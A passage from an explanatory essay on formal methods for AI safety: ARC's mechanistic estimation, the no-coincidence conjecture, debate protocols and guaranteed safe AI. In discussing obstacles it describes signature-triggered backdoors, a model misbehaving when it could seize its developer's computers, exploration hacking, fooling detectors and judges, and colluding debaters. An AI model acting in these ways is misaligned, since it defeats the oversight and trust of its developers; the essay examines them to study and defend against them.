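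In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling overtook them when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the new method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the output was the probability of a neuron exceeding 3, and gave their mechanistic method about as much computation as 5,695 samples need. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

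### Training on the estimates

A developer could use such estimates to train a network as well as to check it. Ordinary training reduces errors on samples, which may never include a rare disaster. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes reducing an estimate of the average error instead, so that the network learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

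If the method improves, it could also help developers build more capable AI sooner. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could greatly improve training efficiency where rare events account for most of the error. They name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where people can state the inputs and the goal exactly. A developer could use the method to train faster in those settings and ignore its safety uses. This risk is a reason to decide in advance how to release a strong result, as with an attack on a cipher.

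### A contest with sampling

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the company AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve the estimators. According to the centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the long-term aim is to answer questions such as whether an AI system would ever undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system on many inputs might not reveal the answer, because a highly intelligent system might recognise a staged temptation. Entrants have only to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling, and the organisers encourage them to use language models.

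Sampling won the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes one entrant's improved cumulant method, which cut the squared error of the standard third-order version by 77%. It was still about eight times worse than running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Another entrant proved that such a set is within 0.024% of the best possible for its size. The proof applies to an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, and only compares methods that fix their inputs in advance and weight each input positively. Further progress will therefore probably have to use the particular network's own weights.

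The organisers then made the networks wider (1,024 neurons) and shallower (16 layers) to help cumulant methods compete, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Submissions closed on 17 October. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on these networks, which put the one-person team around tenth place in September. Claude wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. The post also lists 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement for most of them. A clear score evidently lets one person and an AI system try many ideas on this problem quickly.

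The two phases fit a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the squared error grows roughly like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, a ratio of about 1/130. Depth alone may therefore not rule out cumulant methods for large language models, though transformers differ from MLPs in other ways.

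Training is a bigger problem because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them will then miss what the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center compares its results so far to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step. It plans to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to keep, and to update that advice after each training step. Winer admits that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

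Several of the remaining problems are precise enough for a prover to attempt. One is whether an estimator can match sampling on random networks whose depth grows with their width. Another is whether it can do so on narrow networks as the allowed error shrinks towards zero. A third is whether it can do so on random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. A positive answer to any of these would be an algorithm with a proved bound on its time and error. The Alignment Research Center thinks solving the recurrent case might bring major progress on the whole principle, because structure can arise much more easily in those networks.

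### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Advice can help only if there is something to explain. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a formal conjecture about circuits.

A reversible circuit is one in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which takes a circuit C and a string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

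- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no such π

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates, with the wires connected at random. Each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

Property P would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings of 3n bits, each of those inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number that do so is

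2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

and the chance that none do is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

When n is 10, the expected number of such inputs is 1,024, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have property P, but for a visible reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture says that every circuit with property P has it for a reason that can be written as a short string, even if no human could understand it.

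V may accept some circuits that lack property P, as long as it rejects 99% of random ones, so it doesn't have to be a proof checker. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof of that fact. The connection is that any circuit D with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them all unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, so the conjecture would probably be false without the 1% allowance.

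### What a prover could do with it

The conjecture is precise enough to write in Lean today, and it needs no definition of harm. But an AI system asked simply to prove or refute it would probably fail. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably unprovable from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. Refuting it would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, because if P were equal to NP, then NP would equal coNP, V could check short proofs of property P, and the conjecture would be true.

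A more realistic request is a conditional refutation, where the AI system would try to prove that no V works if some standard cryptographic assumption holds. It could also propose a particular V and search for circuits that have property P but no explanation that V accepts. Even without a proof, a V that survived a long search would be useful because it would define a language for explanations. A third option is to strengthen the conjecture. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, though a commenter on the post questions why the assumption should hold.

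*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) is a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The rare property in this version is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. The expected count works only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. With ordinary ReLU, the outputs grow more alike with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson found that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU is enough to meet this condition.

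Researchers at the Alignment Research Center think that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that if it is false, inscrutable circuits are likely to be common, probably inside AI models too. Either way the evidence would be indirect, because a proof would show that an explanation exists but not that anyone can find it, and because the conjecture concerns every circuit with one artificial property rather than trained networks. A refutation might have more immediate consequences than a proof, which would mostly confirm what these researchers already believe. The center says a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, which would free some talented people for other work.

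### Backdoors, rare triggers and brute facts

The Alignment Research Center points readers to a sequence of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, examines several obstacles to its plans. Winer discusses other obstacles.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes one of the most serious obstacles to such guarantees. A dishonest developer creates a key pair for digital signatures and builds the public key into a network. The network behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and then it does what the developer wants. Testers can't find an input that triggers the backdoor unless they can forge a signature. Someone who read the weights might notice the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors into certain simple networks that no efficient method can detect even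 from the weights, if a standard hardness assumption holds. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, cryptography can be used to hide the workings of any model.

Winer accepts that analysing the finished weights of such a network would be hopeless. He proposes watching the training instead and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This suits a laboratory that trains its own models, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a network from a stranger. A cryptographic proof of how the stranger trained the network might help, if it left no unchecked step at which the stranger could swap the weights. These backdoors don't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because whoever planted one could explain it briefly.

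A trigger may also be so rare that an accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe is misleading. If a random input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of containing a valid signature, that probability is negligible on random inputs, but whoever holds the key can cause a catastrophe at will. Neyman and colleagues would search for the distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes most likely and train the network to behave well on it. No feasible search would find the signed inputs, so defenders would again depend on having watched the training.

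The search looks more promising for triggers that don't involve cryptography. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that it could seize control of its developer's computers. Such evidence might be very rare in training and much more common later. A distribution with many simulations of such situations could make misbehavior likely enough for an estimator to measure, provided the model can't distinguish the simulations from real situations by a signal as hard to fake as a cryptographic signature.

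Some facts are true for no deeper reason. Neyman and colleagues imagine a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten, and which happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation only needs to establish that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can then check the 1,024 cases itself. If it has time to check only some of them, it assumes that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest, and its estimate should still be at least as accurate as one from sampling.

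This reply doesn't cover coincidences that someone has selected for. A developer might try a trillion random networks and keep the one with the strangest behaviour, and the search would be the only cause of that behaviour. An explanation written during training could record that the search took place, but the estimator would have to use that record without verifying it. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, because the laboratory's own software would write the explanation. Verifying such claims might multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, which could be a trillion. So the method doesn't give rival governments the independent check that a Lean proof does.

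Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot, so an estimator has to learn about them from examples. Winer thinks this is safe because, although training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, nothing has shaped the world's requests to do so. That is reasonable for requests from ordinary users, but not for those from attackers, who choose them to cause trouble.

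Finally, an estimator needs a formal definition of the event whose probability it estimates. It can estimate how often an output neuron exceeds 3, but nobody has a formal definition of a catastrophic output. Neyman and colleagues would use a detector made of AI systems that examine each output carefully, and estimate the probability that it raises an alarm. A model smarter than the detector could cause a catastrophe without setting it off. Training the model to lower the estimate could make this more likely, since it would reward the model for avoiding alarms. A low estimate is therefore only as reassuring as the detector is reliable. A reliable detector would have to judge work that it could not have done itself, which is also the aim of debate between AI systems.

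## Proofs that AI debate rewards honest answers

Scalable oversight is the attempt to judge the work of AI systems that are more capable than their judges. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, training should make both systems more honest.

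*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

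### From a million steps to one

Take the rule "square the number, add 1 and keep the last two digits". Starting from 3, eight steps give:

3 → 10 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 26 → 77 → 30 → 1

Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the result is 41, and the judge has time to check only one step. The debate could go like this:

1. The proposer has to state the halfway number, and correctly gives 5. The critic disputes the second half, from 5 to 41.
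2. The proposer claims that the number after six steps is 27. The critic disputes the part from 5 to 27.
3. The proposer claims that the number after five steps is 26. The critic disputes the step from 26 to 27.
4. The judge calculates 26² + 1 = 677, keeps 77, and rules against the proposer.

If a claim about a stretch of the calculation is false, at least one of its halves must be false, whatever midpoint the proposer gives. An honest critic therefore always has something to dispute, and an honest proposer never has to defend a false half. A dispute over eight steps takes three rounds, and one over a million steps takes 20.

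The same method works for far longer calculations. A computer with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so it either stops within that many steps or repeats itself forever. A debate of 300 rounds, with 300 bits in each message, can narrow the computer's whole run to one step. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who reads only one side's written argument can settle only questions in NP.

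Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single untrusted prover can do as much as two debaters. His method, which is related to sumcheck, requires writing the whole calculation as polynomials, and nobody can write human judgement that way. Debate is better suited to oversight because it has no such requirement, so some of the steps can be questions for a person, such as whether an explanation is misleading.

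### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Perfect play assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The critic might have to carry out an entire 2³⁰⁰-step calculation to know which half of it is false.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes found a practical form of this problem in experiments with people at OpenAI. Human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, but one dishonest strategy survived. The dishonest debater gave a complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only insist that there must be a mistake, and the opponent replied that anyone who knew of one should be able to point to it.

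Prime numbers give an exact example. Let N be the product of two secret 500-digit primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √N into a million ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these million subclaims is false. A critic who could always find the false one could factor N by repeating the search inside that range, but factoring a number this large is practically impossible. A critic who guesses has a one in a million chance of picking the false subclaim. The judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because an honest proposer could make the same argument about a real prime.

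The obfuscated-arguments problem is that a dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest one to attempt an infeasible calculation. Irving thinks it threatens every method of scalable oversight once AI systems far exceed human ability, including methods in which a model criticises its own answers.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the first repair, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. The proposer writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for the judge to check, and the judge checks one step that the critic picks. In the calculation above, the proposer would have to list all eight results at the start. The false argument about N fails under these rules because the proposer would have to list more than 10⁴⁹⁹ trial divisions.

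The theorem covers questions that can be settled in a polynomial number of steps, where a step may be consulting a person. For these questions an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. The theorem assumes that the person answers reliably and that the honest side can write out the complete argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the second requirement to documenting how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That would take a lot of work for a large program, and it may be impossible for some correct answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving argued that people and AI models often guess an answer using heuristics and come up with reasons afterwards. A model that reached a correct answer this way might be unable to write out a full argument for it,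 but could still defend the parts that an opponent questioned.

### The prover and the estimator

Prover-estimator debate returns to expanding only part of the argument, but gives the two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
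4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until what remains is simple enough for the judge.

In the example of N, the estimator knows that one of the million ranges contains a factor, but not which one. It can give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing none. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is noticeably wrong, but it doesn't know where the factor is either. The estimator can therefore win without locating the flaw.

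The main results cover questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone able to consult the human judge could check in a limited time. Most computer scientists believe this class of questions is much smaller than PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two properties for questions in this class.

Soundness means that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing comparable to the prover's. For example, suppose the prover can usually tell that the third estimate is too low. The estimator can run a copy of the prover's method on its own draft, find the objection, raise the third estimate, and repeat until the method finds no more reliable objections. This works only if the prover's strategy is fixed first, so that the estimator can copy it.

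Completeness means that an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator, provided that the prover has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on its conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps to be right is unstable. Its conclusion is 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely to be right. An argument from ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which are enough, is more stable. Its conclusion is 99.8% likely if each piece is 90% likely to be right, and still 97% likely if each piece is 80% likely to be right.

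The argument about a million ranges is extremely unstable, since lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9999% can change the conclusion from prime to not prime. The protocol therefore rejects the argument even when N is prime. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and for a prime it could offer a short certificate whose steps both sides can check. But if the prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when its answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol less useful without making it accept false claims. They also think that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on a precise combination of many vague judgements.

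Vague judgements deserve distrust, but useful work often has a fragile step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a public list of open problems, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. For example, if a system misreads the question, everything that follows will be wrong. The theorems handle such points by assuming that everyone knows about them, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

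The pieces of evidence must also be independent. If the ten pieces above all came from one faulty source, the conclusion would be 80% likely instead of 97%. An AI system could mislead the judge by presenting one piece of evidence in ten different forms, and AISI lists detecting this as a separate open problem.

An earlier version of the proof defined stability using the probability of each subclaim conditional on the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error and corrected it by using the unconditional probability of each subclaim. Lean would not have accepted the faulty proof. An AI prover could start by formalising the corrected theorem, since later results are likely to build on it.

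### Three problems ready for a prover

AISI lists ten open problems about debate protocols. Several can be formalised now because they treat the human judge as a function that answers questions, so they don't require a definition of truth or harm. Solving three of them would make prover-estimator debate more efficient or more useful.

The most important problem concerns how much computing the estimator needs, which grows with the number of rounds, the number of subclaims in each round, the required accuracy and the degree of stability. AISI asks for a proof that one of these factors can be removed or that it is unavoidable. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers might be able to use methods that are 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause in the race between laboratories. A method a million times slower would be useless to them. AISI drew up its list before the recent correction,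 when the honest prover's work included a factor of 2^q for q subclaims, or about a million for 20 subclaims. The first step would be to work out what factor remains under the corrected definition.

The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it takes exponential time. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable in general and asks for either a proof that it is or natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time construction. If someone proved it unavoidable, researchers would have to rely on training to find a good estimator, with no guarantee that it would.

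Another problem is to restore counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate leaves out. A reviewer who knows that the company runs a different version of the library can only lower a probability, and because the prover decides which subclaim to pursue, the judge may never hear about the version. A formal version of the problem would be to design a protocol in which both sides can make claims and prove that it keeps soundness and completeness. Such a protocol would show people what is wrong with an answer as well as which side won. Programmers need to know what is wrong to repair the code.

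The last of the three problems is to weaken the assumption, behind completeness, that an honest prover estimates probabilities accurately. Without accurate estimates, it won't know which of the estimator's numbers to challenge. AISI asks whether less accuracy would be enough. One could try to prove that the honest prover still wins when each of its estimates may be wrong by up to δ. This would help systems that have the right answer but only a rough sense of how certain each part is. Under the present theorem such systems may lose, so training could penalise some correct answers.

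Other entries on the list first need a definition. The existing theorems only cover questions that debate can settle correctly. On other questions, the debate could produce any answer, and AISI would like a guarantee that the system at least gives its honest best guess. Its first attempt at a definition is roughly that no small circuit can distinguish the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance, so a system is honest if no check that takes little computation would have exposed its mistakes. A prover could explore the consequences of this definition, but people would have to decide whether it captures what they mean by honesty.

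A correct answer can also be harmful if the question has many correct answers. If a company asks for a secure network design and several designs pass every test, a system with a hidden aim could choose the one it could most easily attack later. One idea on AISI's list is to accept only answers whose fingerprint has a required value, which would leave the system less choice. But if one wording in 1,000 has the right fingerprint, the system can rephrase its preferred answer about 1,000 times until one version passes. A better rule would have to restrict the design itself, and nobody has a formal account of which differences between designs matter.

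### From an equilibrium to a trained model

The theorems describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do noticeably better by changing only its own. AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that such guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium.

Training can move away from an equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first pays the second x × y. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly adjust their numbers by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

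x → x − 0.1y and y → y + 0.1x

Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. After 1,000 updates, the players are about 145 times farther from the equilibrium than when they started. Mathematicians know adjustments that fix this problem in this game, but a debate between large neural networks is much more complicated. AISI asks whether there is a learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

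Developers can sometimes correct such failures by trial and error. Irving described how versions of the Go program AlphaGo reached apparently superhuman ratings in self-play and then lost badly to a person. After the losses exposed the problem, the developers changed the training, and the program went on to beat the person. In debate, developers may not notice anything wrong, because a debater that has learned to fool the judge keeps winning.

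The theorems guarantee correct answers only on average, so even successful training leaves errors in up to a fraction ε of cases. Those errors could be the most damaging ones possible. AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε when people use the system on new kinds of question, and how to limit what the system can do in the cases that go wrong. The Alignment Research Center targets these rare failures with estimates made from a network's weights.

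### Judges who err and models that hold back

The judge in the theorems answers every question correctly by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and combining many judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. If they all share the same misconceptions, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. AISI describes human biases as highly correlated between judges and over time, and asks whether an estimator could block questions that exploit them.

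Debaters that train long enough against a judge with fixed blind spots will probably learn to exploit them. Irving compares a flawed judge to a weak opponent at Go. A program trained only to beat one weak player learns moves that work against that player, and then loses to stronger players.

A model might also deliberately withhold its best answer during training, which AISI calls exploration hacking. Training reinforces behaviour that the model produces, so a model can prevent developers from reinforcing an answer by never giving it. One possible remedy AISI lists is to let debaters propose extensions to a correct answer that could be better. The opponent would then gain by supplying what the first model had withheld, though this helps only if the opponent isn't holding back too.

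Short debates have shown some promise in experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. These judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A judge of superhuman work may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

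Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. Even if each move in a 20-round debate had a 95% chance of being right, there would be only a 36% chance that all 20 were. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long debates that the theorems describe.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

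Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, sees this gap as a reason to do theory. Current models are below human level in many ways, so experiments on them may reveal little about supervising systems far above human level. A mathematical model can describe such a system before anyone builds it. The results would usually be asymptotic guarantees, which hold in the limit as training, computing and the quality of human judgements improve. They would rest on openly stated assumptions. Like a proof that P ≠ NP, they would describe behaviour in the limit without specifying how much improvement is enough in practice.

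Irving says "currently you absolutely cannot" prove, even in a toy setting, that existing methods of scalable oversight would keep working. He would also value a proof that one training method fails against a certain obstacle while another succeeds, because laboratories would then know which to develop. A proof that every known method fails could strengthen the case for slowing down, which he already supports. He expects AI systems to speed up this work more easily than they could speed up experimental research, since a computer can check a proof.

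In August 2026, Irving and Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. No theorem about debate could settle this dispute, because an institution can ignore a sound method or apply it carelessly.

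They may disagree less about how exact the solution must be. Irving told 80,000 Hours that if developers have to specify a superhuman system's goals precisely, "we're not going to make it". He hopes they don't have to, because a system that is already fairly well behaved may help supervise its own further training and correct small errors. A debate protocol could help with this if honest answers won reliably enough at each stage. But if small errors grow from one stage to the next, a guarantee about each stage separately would not be enough.

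Yudkowsky had made two more specific objections in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system trained on their ratings learns those errors too. The theorems assume that raters don't make such errors, and AISI's list includes this as an unsolved problem. He also argued that developers can't rely on playing AI systems off against each other once they are capable enough to coordinate.

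Irving illustrates the value of opposition with Robert Moses, a New York official who wrote bills with hidden clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, and Irving argues that an equally skilled rival would have exposed them before the vote. This is a good argument for having a critic, provided the critic wants to expose the clauses. In the theorems, one debater's gain is always the other's loss, so they gain nothing by cooperating during the debate. Two trained models might still cooperate if they had goals other than the reward, such as avoiding further changes to their goals. Ruling that out would require a theorem about the goals that training produces, and that is much harder to state than a theorem about the rules of a debate.

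## Formal definitions of safe behaviour

A theorem about the rules of a debate can leave the debaters' goals undefined. Other researchers want theorems about what an AI system will do in the world, for example that it causes no serious harm or that it stops when its operator tells it to. Most of the work is in stating these theorems formally, and an AI prover can't start until someone has done that.

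### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals with three parts. (Dalrymple is also known as Davidad.) A world model is a mathematical description of how actions lead to effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, M the world model and φ the specification, the guarantee is:

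Pr[ π violates φ, if the world behaves as M describes ] ≤ δ

A specification such as "injures nobody" needs a world model because whether a program meets it depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer, whereas a sorting program can be specified by its input and output alone.

A small δ is worth little if M may be wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a chemical plant's controller has at most a one in a million chance of causing an accident this year. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that M omits a relevant danger, such as a corroding valve, and that an omitted danger would cause an accident one time in ten. The real risk is then about

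0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or a thousand times the proved bound. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change this, while halving the chance of an omission would halve the risk. A better prover helps with the first term, but the second depends on how well people know the plant.

Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. For this bound to guarantee a 99% chance of a safe year, ε must be below about 3 in 10 billion, which is roughly one error a century.

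*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives an example of a world model that omits a danger. A warehouse robot that learned mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange would have the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This works where the robot can tell that it has little data, but not for a danger that nobody has thought to measure.

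### Pumps, power grids and chatbots

The amount that a world model must contain varies enormously between tasks.

| System | Specification | What the world model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Drug pump | Never delivers more than the prescribed dose in an hour | The pump's motor, valves and sensors |
| Power grid controller | Keeps the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz | The generators, and the largest sudden change in supply or demand |
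| Chatbot | Causes no serious harm | Each user's health, knowledge and intentions, and everybody the user might affect |

The grid shows what a proof in a bounded case looks like. Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz. Suppose the controller removes a fifth of any deviation each second, while changes in supply and demand add a disturbance w of at most 0.08 hertz in either direction:

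x → 0.8x + w

If x is between −0.4 and 0.4, then one second later it is at most 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.4 in either direction. A grid that starts between 49.6 and 50.4 hertz therefore stays in that range, which is inside Britain's legal limits. Staying in the range is an invariant, like the one for copying bytes into a block of memory. The same argument would work for a neural network controller if somebody proved that its outputs always shrink the deviation by that much.

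The proof depends on the limit on w. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line and two large power stations disconnected almost at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. Losing both stations would have broken the assumption of a theorem like the one above, so the theorem, though still true, would not have applied. But engineers can use decades of records to choose the limit, and can argue about whether it should cover the loss of one power station or two.

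Designers can also prepare for the world model to fail. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor can compare what happens with what the world model predicts and hand control to the backup if they differ. The safety proof then covers the combination, so the main controller can be a network that nobody understands. This works only if the monitor notices the problem while the backup can still deal with it.

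Grid operators might well use such a guarantee. According to *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project on controlling small devices connected to the grid, the lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from adopting AI for this.

Nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot, for the same reason that a sandbox's gate can't test whether a message is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

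Even a specification that seems exact can forbid the wrong actions. Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients without surgery and 2% with it. A rule that no action may carry more than a 1% risk of death would stop a medical AI from recommending the surgery. Ammann's plan allows specifications that compare an action's risk with the risk if the system did nothing, which would permit the surgery. But the world model must then also predict what happens without the AI, which gets harder as society comes to depend on the AI more. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the AI's job, the AI doing nothing may no longer be a safe baseline.

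### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules that formal verification would need. Even with such rules, he wrote, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

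Dalrymple and colleagues, including Ammann, had already replied to the charge that the world is too complex to model. They answered that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, the model can list everything a person might do, and the specification must then hold in every case. Suppose a robot arm is bolted to the floor, needs half a second to stop, and begins stopping whenever anyone comes within five metres of its reach. It can't hit a person while moving unless that person approaches at more than ten metres a second. The proof doesn't depend on predicting where anyone will walk. However, the arm will often stand idle, and a system with a wider range of actions would have to stand idle much more.

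Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need one. This is the weakest of their replies, since an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them.

Their last reply was that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is right, and a good reason to write the model down. But an engineer who lists her assumptions may find that the δ she can justify is 5%, which is useful to know but isn't a guarantee anyone wants.

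Biology is the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biological guarantees some advocates want would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That may be too pessimistic now that AI systems contribute to research, but a theorem prover alone won't supply the missing facts, which people have to get from experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

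The dispute is therefore mostly about scope. Dickson's objections don't rule out a useful theorem about a drug pump's dose, but the replies don't show how to write one that covers everything a general-purpose agent might do.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

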